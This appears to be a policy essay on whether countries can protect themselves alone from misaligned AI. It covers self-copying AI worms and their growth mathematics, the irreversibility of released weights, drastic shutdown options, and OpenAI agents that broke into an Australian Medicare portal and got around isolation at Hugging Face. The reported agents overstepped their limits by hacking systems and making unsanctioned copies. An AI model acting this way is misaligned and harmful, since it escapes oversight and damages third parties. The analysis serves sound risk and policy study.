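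A model might also spread without a general tendency to copy itself. Suppose a company gives an agent a task that takes several weeks, and the agent starts backup copies on other machines so that a crash won't interrupt its work. The agent would still be working on the company's task, but in a way nobody intended. Air and colleagues expect training for long tasks to encourage this sort of behaviour.

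Newer models can be less restrained than older ones. In September 2026, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people install, so it can reach many organisations at once.

### When a few copies become many

Escaped copies become a lasting problem only if they multiply faster than people remove them. Let R be the average number of running copies that one copy leaves after a week, counting itself if it is still running. If R stays the same, the expected number of copies after n weeks is

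N(n) = N(0) × Rⁿ

where N(0) is the number at the start. At R = 1.1, 100 copies become about 1,190 after 26 weeks. At R = 0.9, they shrink to about 6.

A moderate change in defence can make the difference between these outcomes. Suppose that each week, each copy sets up 0.3 new copies on average and defenders remove 20% of the existing copies. Then R is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. If defenders remove 40% instead, R is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. Defenders therefore only need to keep removing copies faster than new ones appear, rather than find every copy at once, though they may have to keep this up for months.

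Luck also matters when there are few copies. Suppose the number of successors varies around R according to the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counting independent chance events. Let q be the probability that a line started by one copy eventually dies out. The line dies out only if the lines of all its successors do, which for k successors has probability qᵏ. Averaging over the possible values of k gives

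q = e^(R(q − 1))

At R = 1.1 the solution is about 0.82, so a line that starts from a single copy dies out about 82% of the time. If ten copies escape and their fates are independent, the chance that all ten lines die out is about 14%. With a hundred copies, it is about four in a billion. An early response is therefore much more useful than a late one, even when R is only slightly above 1.

In reality R would not stay constant. In the experiment by Guan and colleagues, one copy of the worm led to about 20 others within a week, so R was roughly 20. If that rate continued for a month, there would be well over 100,000 copies. But the spread slowed even within the week, because the worm was running out of machines that it could easily enter. Several things would raise or lower R outside a laboratory:

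- The supply of suitable machines matters most. R falls as the easy targets run out, and rises if models become small enough to run on ordinary computers.
- Copying is already fast. Air and colleagues found that each step took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas they cite a figure of 10 days for the time a typical organisation takes to detect an intruder.
- Better hacking raises R, and faster repair of security flaws lowers it.
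- Cloud providers lower R if they notice suspicious customers and close their accounts.

The assumption that copies succeed or fail independently is also doubtful, because copies of one model have the same weaknesses. If investigators find a reliable way to recognise one copy, they may be able to find most of the others, and R would drop suddenly. R could also jump if one copy found a new way into a common type of server and shared it with the others.

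### What earlier computer worms suggest

People have dealt with self-copying software for decades and have usually got it under control. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that disabled several thousand computers, mostly in the United States, where most of the internet then was. The worm kept reinfecting machines until they were too overloaded to run anything else. Programmers at several universities worked out how to stop it in about a day, and most sites recovered within days.

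NotPetya did far more damage. It began in Ukraine in June 2017, through an update to tax software, and soon reached companies in many other countries. Guan and colleagues put the cost at more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which its chairman said took ten days. The journalist Andy Greenberg later reported that Maersk could restore one vital part of its network only because a power cut happened to disconnect a computer in Ghana that held a backup before the worm reached it.

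A worm can also become harmless without disappearing. Conficker, which appeared in 2008, still turned up on old machines more than a decade later. Security researchers had taken over many of the internet addresses it contacted for instructions, so the remaining copies could do little.

These cases count against premise 2, but an AI-driven worm would lack two weaknesses that older worms had. Conficker depended on orders from outside, whereas the worm that Guan and colleagues built carried its own model and ran it on machines it had taken over, so defenders had no central computer to seize. Older worms also relied on a fixed set of security flaws, and defenders could stop them by repairing those flaws, but an AI-driven worm can look for others.

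The worm can even use flaws that people discovered after its model was trained. Three of the machines that Guan and colleagues included had flaws that became public in 2026, after the model's training data ended. The worm read public descriptions of these flaws and took full control of the machines in 41 of 67 attempts. NotPetya spread widely through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed months earlier, because many organisations had not installed the fix. Organisations would have even less time to install a fix if a worm could use a new flaw within days.

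Defenders can use AI too. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and repair flaws before an attacker uses them. But according to Martin, Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker can accept an AI agent that occasionally crashes a machine, but a hospital's security team cannot.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

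An AI system can spread without copying itself, because people can copy it. When a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people may download them within days. Deleting the original file doesn't remove the copies on other people's computers. The weights of the larger Qwen model in Palisade's test take up about 119 gigabytes and fit on a cheap portable drive.

Developers also can't repair copies of a model that other people have downloaded. AISI explains that users can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests and turn off any additional monitoring. If someone finds a weakness, the developer can publish a better version, but it can't replace the old one on computers it doesn't control.

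Recalling a released model that turned out to be misaligned would depend on the cooperation of every user in every country. Many users would presumably stop running it once they heard about the problem, but some would not hear, some would not believe the warning, and others would find the model too useful to give up.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, says that if the weights of a catastrophically dangerous model became public, and the model could run on a group of computers that no government monitors, it could be effectively impossible to stop people from using it. The paper considers it very likely that such a model would be small enough to run this way. Authorities might still be able to intervene if the weights had reached only a limited group. Publishing weights is therefore unusual among a developer's decisions,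 because neither the developer nor its government can reverse it later.

A model's weights do nothing until someone runs them, so a release that nobody can reverse is not yet a catastrophe. Developers have released many open-weight models so far without causing a catastrophe. That is reassuring about those models, but it is weak evidence about the safety of more capable ones.

### Finding the copies and shutting them down

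The best reason to doubt that a highly capable system could spread beyond recall is the amount of hardware it would need. Even the larger Qwen model in Palisade's test, which is far less capable than GPT-6.2 Astra, needs two data-centre chips that together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. The most capable models may need much more hardware. Data-centre owners pay for the electricity and want to use the chips themselves. An owner who finds an unknown program using them can turn the machine off.

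This is compatible with the view in *The Closing Window* that a dangerous model could easily run on unmonitored computers. A company or government that wants to run such a model needs only chips that no outsider inspects, whereas an escaped system has to find such chips and use them without their owner noticing.

Copying a model also leaves traces, including large file transfers, unusual use of chips and searches for other machines on the network. Air and colleagues think detection is possible in principle but see several difficulties. Their agents moved the weights and set up the copies in different ways, so there was no single pattern to search for. Large transfers and busy chips are also normal in a company that works with AI.

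A large model might outwit the people looking for it, but few machines can run it. Recalling the most capable systems is therefore probably feasible at present, provided that the owners of those machines cooperate. This may not last, because small models can run on many more machines and, although they are less able to outwit people, they keep improving. Both of the smaller Qwen models that copied themselves in Palisade's test are near the size that a powerful home computer can run.

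If ordinary methods failed, governments would have only drastic ones left. Vermeer (2025) examined three of these for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He chose measures that one country could in principle carry out quickly and alone against a rogue AI that had already spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat.

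One way to try to stop a rogue AI that has spread beyond recall is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse disables electronics over a wide area. The pulse would also disable computers at hospitals, power stations and water companies. Large numbers of people could die without these services, and another nuclear power might mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

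Another option is to shut down the internet everywhere, for example by interfering with the system that separate networks use to exchange data. The Ukrainian news site 112.ua, summarizing the options, reports that this could be practically impossible because the internet has so many cables and alternative routes. A successful shutdown would also cut off payments, deliveries and much of the communication people would need to coordinate a response. Copies already running on isolated machines could continue.

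The remaining option is to release a specialised AI system to hunt down the rogue one. This would do less immediate harm, but the rogue AI might turn the hunter to its own advantage. The hunter's makers would also have to be confident that they had aligned it properly, shortly after someone had failed to align another system.

*No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (Deep News, 2025), which summarises the study, reports that none of the three methods is a reliable solution and stresses their severe collateral damage. If people could stop a system only by these means, they would already have lost control of it, because the losses would be unacceptable. Stopping it would also harm countries that had nothing to do with the system, because the effects of an electromagnetic pulse or a worldwide internet shutdown would cross borders.

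## Whether a country can protect itself alone

Premise 3 is that no country could protect itself alone from a misaligned system that could cause a catastrophe and spread too far to be recalled. Economic theory helps to work out when this would be true. Australia experienced a minor case of the problem in June 2026, when an AI agent run by an American company broke into one of its government websites.

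### The lowest dyke

In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low, round island divided into wedges, one for each inhabitant, who builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. In a storm the sea comes in over the lowest dyke, so an inhabitant who builds a high dyke is still flooded if a neighbour builds a low one. Hirshleifer called such protection a weakest-link good, a shared benefit whose level depends on whoever contributes least.

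Some other shared benefits are summed goods, which depend only on the total contribution. Keeping a tonne of a factory's carbon dioxide out of the air helps the climate equally wherever the factory is. Others are best-shot goods, which depend only on the largest contribution. Hirshleifer's example was a ring of anti-missile batteries firing at a single incoming missile, where one hit saves everyone, however many batteries miss.

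Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, applied these distinctions to relations between states in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot good, since one capable country could do it for the whole planet. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link good. By the early 1970s most countries had got rid of the disease, but they remained exposed to imported cases as long as it circulated anywhere. Rich countries therefore had a selfish reason to help poor ones eliminate it, and the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the eradication campaign despite the Cold War. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

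Smallpox also shows that one problem can involve two kinds of public good. Edward Jenner's vaccine of 1796 was a best-shot contribution, because once one person had found it, everyone could use it. Vaccinating enough people in every country was a weakest-link task that took until 1977. AI safety may also involve both kinds. A single laboratory could discover and publish a reliable way to align AI systems, but every developer of dangerous systems would still have to apply it.

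Hirshleifer found that people have less reason to free-ride on a weakest-link good, such as the dykes around an island, than on other shared goods, because nobody can leave the work to the neighbours. But nobody gains by building higher than the lowest dyke, so everyone may settle for a low one. Unlike his islanders, an AI developer that skips precautions may also gain an advantage, such as reaching the market first.

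### How much one country's caution achieves

Suppose that several developers are building powerful AI, and let pᵢ be the chance that developer i causes a worldwide catastrophe in a given year. The world escapes only if every developer avoids one. If the developers' failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

where ∏ means multiplying together the terms for all the developers. The table applies this to five developers that start at 2% a year each. The figures are illustrations, not estimates of the real risk.

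| What the developers do | World risk per year | World risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All five stay at 2% | 9.6% | 64% |
| One cuts its risk to 0.5% | 8.2% | 58% |
| One stops altogether | 7.8% | 55% |
| Three cut their risk to 0.5% | 5.4% | 43% |
| All five cut their risk to 0.5% | 2.5% | 22% |

A country with one of the five developers can make that developer four times safer and still face most of the original risk of 9.6% a year. Even closing the developer down would leave a risk of 7.8%. A country that hosts three of the developers could bring the risk down to 5.4% through its own laws. Most countries have no leading developer and can't reduce the risk in this way.

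Strictly speaking, this is a weakest-link good only when one developer is much worse than the others. If one developer runs a risk of 20% a year and the other four run 0.5% each, the world's risk is 21.6%, and it would still be 20% if those four gave up AI entirely. When the individual risks are small and similar, the formula gives nearly the same result as adding them up, so each developer's caution helps a little.

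The developers' risks are probably not independent, because developers use similar methods and hire from the same pool of researchers. At the extreme, they might all share one undiscovered flaw that has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The world's risk would then be 2% rather than 9.6%, but one developer's withdrawal would not reduce it at all. A country acting alone would therefore be even less able to protect itself.

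One country's precautions can also change how others behave, which the formula leaves out. Other developers might adopt a safety method the country publishes, or take more risks to overtake it while it is being careful.

### When one optimist is enough

This can go wrong even if nobody is reckless. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg considered groups in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member means well and tries to judge whether the step would do more good than harm. The group will still act too often, because the most optimistic member can act without the others' agreement.

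Suppose five developers are each considering a step that is in fact unsafe, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If the five agreed to act only when a majority thought the step safe, at least three would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of anyone going ahead would fall to about 0.9%.

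The unilateralist's curse is worst for steps that nobody can reverse, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model. If four of five developers with such a model decided to keep it private, the fifth could still make it available to everyone by publishing its own version.

Bostrom and colleagues suggested that members of such groups should sometimes defer to the others, even when they think the others are wrong. However, a majority can also block a step that would have been safe and useful. A government can impose something similar within its borders by requiring a company to get a second opinion before going ahead, but it cannot require this of a company abroad.

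### Laws for developers at home

The United States offers the best test of what domestic rules can achieve because several leading developers are based there. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and allows 72 hours for reporting an incident.

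Federal rules are looser. On 29 September 2026, companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

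If these measures work, they lower the risk from several of the world's most capable developers at once. For the United States, this is the fourth row of the table. The measures don't directly reduce the risk from Chinese developers, and a voluntary accord can't bind an American company that decides to leave it.

A country can extend its rules abroad to some degree by making them a condition of doing business. The European Union's AI Act, for example, applies to foreign companies that place general-purpose models on the European market, and few developers would want to lose so many customers. But such a rule has less effect on a model that a company never sells and runs only inside its own data centres, and the Australian breach came from such a model.

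### The breach of the Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI trains its models to research difficult questions by giving them practice tasks. In June 2026, one experimental model had to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. OpenAI did not intend to release this model and ran it without full safeguards. According to OpenAI, the model was supposed to use published statistics. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's account.

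After failing to get non-public data held by the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the model turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the agency Services Australia that researchers use to look up health spending. (Medicare is Australia's public health insurance.) It found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It used this access to read internal files and source code, retrieve aggregate statistics and write files to the server, while still looking for the figure on skin medicines.

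The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The case closely fits the definition of misalignment, because nobody told the agent to break in and the person who set the task presumably wanted only a number from a public table.

Neither OpenAI nor Australia noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI found it only after the attack on Hugging Face in July prompted the company to review old training and test runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) recounts what happened next, drawing on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The last two dates below come from ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

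| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff see the email during a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the flaw exists | 88 |
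| About 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of the breach | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, taking almost eight weeks to discover the breach and another four to tell anyone in Australia. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that this had been a mistake. Australian officials added to the delay by taking nine days to pass the news from a public inbox to the prime minister's office. Until the briefing on 22 September, the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done.

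Some details remain in dispute or unclear:

- OpenAI's first email told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, such as passwords or keys. Its public statement at the end of September said that the model had retrieved credentials.
- ABC News reported that Albanese dated the breach to 18 July. The tabled documents put it on 19 June in Australia, which was still 18 June in much of the United States, so the July date is probably a slip.
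- OpenAI's statement covered activity on four government websites. By early October the number was at least five, though not all of these cases were break-ins. At the health and welfare institute, for example, the agents seem to have downloaded only public material. At Victoria's health department they used an access key that had been left exposed, and OpenAI says it is unclear how much of that information was meant to be accessible.

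The breach did very little harm on the scale of premise 1. No one died, no essential service stopped for long, and the agent did not stay in the system. Investigators have found no sign that it saw anyone's medical records. Defence minister Richard Marles said the information the agent reached was "not particularly sensitive" and that the government had since made it public. Albanese called the direct implications minor.

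### What Australia could do about it

The breach supports premise 3 less than it may appear to. Australia could have prevented it alone by repairing the flaw or taking the portal off the public internet. Marles compared the portal to something behind a fence that was not very high, and Kwon told the inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". Once the government knew, it closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems without needing anyone's permission.

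Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). By then the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents, and it was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for more incidents. No government could have run that search itself, since the records belonged to OpenAI.

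Better monitoring by the Australian government might have caught the agent during the breach. But in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the prime minister's department (PM&C) accepts that AI developers "have the greatest visibility" of what their models can do and how they behave. PM&C called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that Australia had designed its procedures for malicious attacks and was slow to see why this incident mattered. It judged the immediate damage less important than what the breach revealed about how prepared the country was.

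The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November. It plans to create an AI safety regulator that can impose significant penalties, and it wants developers to report incidents quickly and let outsiders check their models. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a possible new "failure to prevent" crime for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. Legislation is due in 2027.

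These measures could give OpenAI a good reason to be more careful, but they could not undo the breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) relays a Guardian report that the company will face no criminal penalties for it. The AI researcher Toby Walsh doubts that fines are enough of a threat, because such companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". He wants their leaders to be criminally liable. SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, which is about what OpenAI was spending on its search every two days.

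The law in California, OpenAI's home state, would not have helped much either. SB 53 was already in force in June, but it counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. OpenAI therefore probably had no duty under that part of the law to report the breach. If it had been required to report, the report would have gone to emergency officials in California, and nothing in the law would have ensured that they told the Australian government.

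Australia was also fortunate that the company was OpenAI, which sells its products there. OpenAI's chief executive spoke to the prime minister, one of its senior executives flew to Sydney to apologise, and the company promised money for Australian cyber defences. A developer with no business in Australia, based in a country on bad terms with it, could have ignored every request. PM&C seems aware of how much depends on goodwill, because it recommends persuading AI companies to set up research and safety work in Australia to "maximise leverage" over them.

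### Better defences and the case for resilience

The best argument against premise 3 is that a country doesn't need to control foreign developers if it can withstand what their systems do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a general version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society about as gradually as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. They also think much of the protection has to come from defenses at the targets of an attack. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information needed to distinguish advertising from fraud, but email filters and alert staff can stop the fraud whether a person or an AI wrote it.

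Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience and prefer it to restricting advanced AI to a few companies. Under such a restriction, everybody would depend on those companies' precautions, and one failure could do enormous damage. Hugging Face's success in shutting out OpenAI's agents supports them on this point.

The risk formula shows how powerful resilience could be. Suppose a country's defences stop a share d of the catastrophes that would otherwise reach it. Its own yearly risk is then

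P = 1 − ∏(1 − (1 − d)pᵢ)

With five developers at 2% each and d at 75%, the country's risk is 2.5%, the same as if each developer had cut its risk to 0.5%. The country would have achieved this without negotiating with anyone. Any country can try to raise d, including one with no AI industry.

Much of this work is cheap and familiar. PM&C recommends replacing outdated technology and exposing fewer systems to the internet, which would also help against human criminals. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* asks company boards to accept that online services will sometimes go down briefly while staff install urgent repairs. The agency evidently thinks many organisations still put convenience ahead of security.

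Speed is the main difficulty for a country trying to protect itself alone. A government advisory described in iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* warns that AI is cutting the time attackers take to exploit a newly discovered flaw from days to hours. It also warns of a "vulnerability storm", in which new flaws could appear faster than anyone can repair them.

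Countries can also defend themselves alone against disease, up to a point. New Zealand closed its border to most travellers in March 2020 and had stopped Covid-19 from spreading at home by June. Only a few dozen people there died of it before most adults had been vaccinated. Better ventilation, stocks of protective masks and early detection of new diseases would help against a pathogen from any source, including one that a misaligned AI system helped to create. But New Zealand's isolation was costly and temporary, and the vaccines that allowed it to reopen came from abroad.

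Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues for resilience in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She writes that a dangerous new ability usually appears first in one or two expensive models, and becomes cheap and widely available only later. She calls this interval an adaptation buffer, and argues that governments should use it to strengthen their defences because they are unlikely to stop the ability from eventually spreading.

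Toner was writing about misuse, and her argument does not carry over easily to misalignment. Criminals mostly have to wait until a capable model becomes available to them, but a misaligned model can do harm while its developer is still training it, before the buffer has begun. The agents that broke into the Medicare portal in June, and most of those that broke into Hugging Face in July, ran on internal models that no outside defender could have studied. This is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because a slow spread of AI through the economy gives institutions little protection from a system that causes damage before its developer has put it to use.

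The other difficulty is with d itself, because defences do not stop every threat equally well. They tend to stop less capable systems, but a catastrophe is most likely to come from a system capable enough to get past them. Suppose a country's defences block 75% of ordinary attacks but only 10% of the attempts that could become a catastrophe. Its yearly risk of catastrophe would then be 8.7%, only slightly lower than the 9.6% it would face with no defences. The defences would still be worth building, because they would prevent many smaller disasters.

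### Whether one good AI could defend everyone

Resilience would look much stronger if countries used AI to defend themselves. Developers already use AI to find flaws in software, and a country could use it to monitor networks, repair systems and design vaccines. Some people hope that one well-aligned AI, more capable than any other, could protect the whole world from misaligned ones. Safety would then be a best-shot good, like deflecting an asteroid, because everyone would be protected if the best developer succeeded first, however careless the worst one was.

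Unlike an escaped system, such a defender could run openly on as many chips as its owners could buy. It could also study known kinds of misbehaviour in advance, and governments and companies would presumably help it.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, doubted that this would be enough in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people.) He argued that destroying things is often easier than protecting them. An attacker needs only one way into a power grid, water supply or laboratory, so a defender has to guard all of them.

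Byrnes also thought that the defender would face restrictions that an out-of-control system could ignore. Responsible owners would supervise their AI, keep it within the law and be reluctant to let it do anything drastic. An out-of-control system could lie, steal and endanger millions of people. The most effective defence might be to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous system, perhaps by sabotaging rival projects, but people careful enough to build a well-aligned AI may be the least willing to use it that way.

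Byrnes did not show that defence is impossible, and much depends on how far ahead the defender is. With a lead of several years, the defender might have time to repair most of the world's important software, but a few months might not be enough. Organisations would also have to install the repairs, which many had neglected to do before NotPetya. Developing the repairs is a best-shot good, because one capable defensive AI could be enough. Installing them is a weakest-link good, because protection depends on every hospital and water company accepting them.

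Even if a defender worked, most countries would still depend on someone else for their safety, so premise 3 would largely stand. Suppose an American company built a defender that could protect the whole planet. Australia would be safe only if the company had aligned it properly and its owners chose to keep protecting Australia. Only the country in control of the defender could rely on its own precautions, and it would have gained great power over all the others.

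### Harms that a state can limit alone

How well a state can protect itself depends mainly on the kind of harm.

| Harm | What a state can do alone | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| A break-in to an exposed system | Repair flaws, take systems off the internet, watch for intruders | Prompt warning from the developer |
| A worm that disables computers | Keep offline backups and practise working without computers | Removal of copies running abroad, which could reinfect its machines |
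| Dependence on a faulty foreign model | Keep a replacement ready and limit what the model controls | Honest information about the fault |
| A pandemic caused by an AI system | Detect cases early, close borders for a time, keep stocks of equipment | Vaccines, trade, and control of the outbreak elsewhere |
| A takeover by AI systems that already control a powerful company or army abroad | Very little | Prevention where the systems are built |

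Premise 3 is mostly false for the harms in the upper rows. A competent government can keep them small or recover from them, and it should not wait for a treaty to do so. The main help it needs from abroad is information, some of which it could get by making disclosure a condition of doing business.

The pandemic is an intermediate case, since a country that closes its border gains time but cannot stay closed forever. A takeover is the clearest case of harm that a country cannot prevent alone. By the time such a system reached a country's borders, it would already have overcome a more powerful company or state, so better firewalls at home would make little difference. Good domestic laws could still prevent a takeover from starting in that country, but its people would remain exposed to systems built anywhere else.

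## How far AI resembles nuclear weapons

Countries have depended on one another's restraint since 1945, when the United States built and used the first nuclear weapons. The argument about misaligned AI concerns accidents, whereas people who compare AI with nuclear weapons usually have in mind a deliberate attack by one government on another. The explosion at Chernobyl and the wartime fear that a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere are closer nuclear parallels.

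### Similarities and differences

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) list ten features that AI and nuclear weapons share, including catastrophic risk, peaceful as well as violent uses, and a background of rivalry between great powers. But they think the differences matter more.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Two bombs killed more than 100,000 people in 1945 | No catastrophe so far, and experts disagree about what is possible |
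| Scarce inputs | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips |
| Visibility | Reactors, enrichment plants and tests leave physical traces | Large data centres are easy to see, but the models inside them are not |
| Makers | Nine states | Dozens of companies, a few of them well ahead |
| Civilian value | Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy | Useful in almost every industry |
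| Who decides on use | A few political leaders | Anyone with access, and agents choose many steps themselves |
| Can it act or copy itself? | No | Yes, to a growing degree |

The last two rows matter most for accidents. A warhead in storage does nothing until people arm it, and many warheads have electronic locks that prevent even their guards from setting them off without a code. Klyman and Piliero write that the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union, since each side was safer if nobody could fire the other's weapons without authority. Jason Matheny, a former American deputy national security adviser, has called for an AI equivalent that countries would want their competitors to use too. It would be harder to make because an AI system, unlike a bomb, can look for a way around its lock. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had found ways around OpenAI's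 isolation.

The need for scarce inputs looks more like a similarity between AI and nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero point out that few organisations have the computing power to build advanced models, and that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of it. However, the number of chips a developer needs for a given level of ability keeps falling as researchers find more efficient methods, while a bomb still takes several kilograms of plutonium, not much less than in 1945, because physics sets a minimum.

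### The fear of burning the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. Edward Teller asked whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Each fusion would release energy that heated the surrounding air and caused more fusion, until the fire had spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer travelled to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, who directed the laboratory in Chicago, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). The physicists feared the kind of harm that premises 1 and 2 describe, because one device in one place could have killed people everywhere without its makers intending it.

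Hans Bethe, who later headed the theory division at Los Alamos, soon estimated that the chance was extremely low. Emil Konopinski then worked on the problem in more detail. He, Teller and Cloyd Marvin summarised the physics in LA-602, a secret report from 1946, the year after the first test. A fire in the air can spread only if the hot region produces energy faster than it loses it. The report compares the two rates at each temperature T:

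S(T) = rate of energy loss / rate of energy production

S is the "safety factor". If it stays above 1 at every temperature, the fire dies out.

Hot air loses energy mainly because its electrons give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The physicists could calculate this loss, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about it. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that two nuclei react whenever they touch. Even so, the lowest value of S was about 1.6, at a temperature of more than a hundred billion degrees.

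No bomb of the time could have come close to starting a self-sustaining reaction in the air. The smallest ball of air that could keep the reaction going had a radius of about 57 metres. On the report's figures, heating it enough would have required completely fissioning more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, while the first bomb fissioned roughly one kilogram.

The physicists could answer the question in advance because they knew how the disaster would have to happen and could put an upper limit on the quantity they hadn't measured. Wiescher and Langanke recount that measurements at Oak Ridge in the 1950s confirmed that the physicists had erred on the safe side. Nitrogen behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, which is not true of AI models that can recognise a test.

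It is less clear how certain the physicists were. Bethe told the journalist John Horgan in a 1991 interview that the danger had not even crossed his mind during the first test (transcript in Horgan, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). Wiescher and Langanke write that nobody could rule out ignition without data on the reactions. LA-602 itself recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

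According to a popular story, Compton approved the test after calculating the odds of disaster. Horgan traces the story to a 1959 interview in which the odds were slightly less than one in three million. Bethe replied that the interviewer had completely misunderstood Compton and that there was "no chance whatever". *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) calls the story apocryphal and gives the odds as three in 100,000, about ninety times the figure in the interview.

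That paper uses the name "Compton constant" for the probability that people lose control of a superintelligent system. The researchers propose to estimate it from games in which a weaker AI system supervises a stronger one. They also show how the danger grows with repetition. If one developer or another takes a 1% risk of losing control every month, the chance of still being in control after five years is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%.

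Such games are a sensible way to begin, but they cannot provide the kind of assurance that LA-602 gave. A stronger system might defeat its supervisor by a method that the games do not include, and no law of nature limits how well it could do. The atmospheric case shows that a terrifying possibility can turn out to be baseless, but the physicists learned this by calculation, and nobody knows how to do the corresponding calculation for AI.

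### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

Chernobyl resembles the recent AI incidents more closely. On 26 April 1986, a reactor at the nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test that operators were carrying out with the emergency cooling system switched off. Because of a design flaw, the reactor's power could surge under some conditions when operators inserted the control rods to shut it down. Engineers had seen this effect at another station in 1983, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know about the danger.

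OpenAI's July test also ran without the usual safeguards, after staff had missed earlier warnings or failed to pass them on. In both cases, people trying to learn something about safety caused the accident they should have been guarding against.

About 30 people died within a few months of the 1986 Chernobyl explosion, and the authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people that year. Estimates of later cancer deaths vary widely. Wind carried fallout across much of Europe, and some sheep farmers in Wales, more than 2,000 kilometres away, could not sell their animals freely until 2012. Britain could test the sheep and restrict their sale, but it could not stop the fallout from arriving.

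The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. On 28 April, workers at a Swedish nuclear power station found radioactive material on a colleague's shoes and at first suspected their own reactor. Moscow announced the accident that evening, almost three days after the explosion.

Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If an accident may spread dangerous radioactivity across a border, the country where it happens must immediately tell the countries it could affect, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must report the time, place and type of accident. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed during the Cold War. Signing was easier because the duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, so neither had to reveal much about its arsenal.

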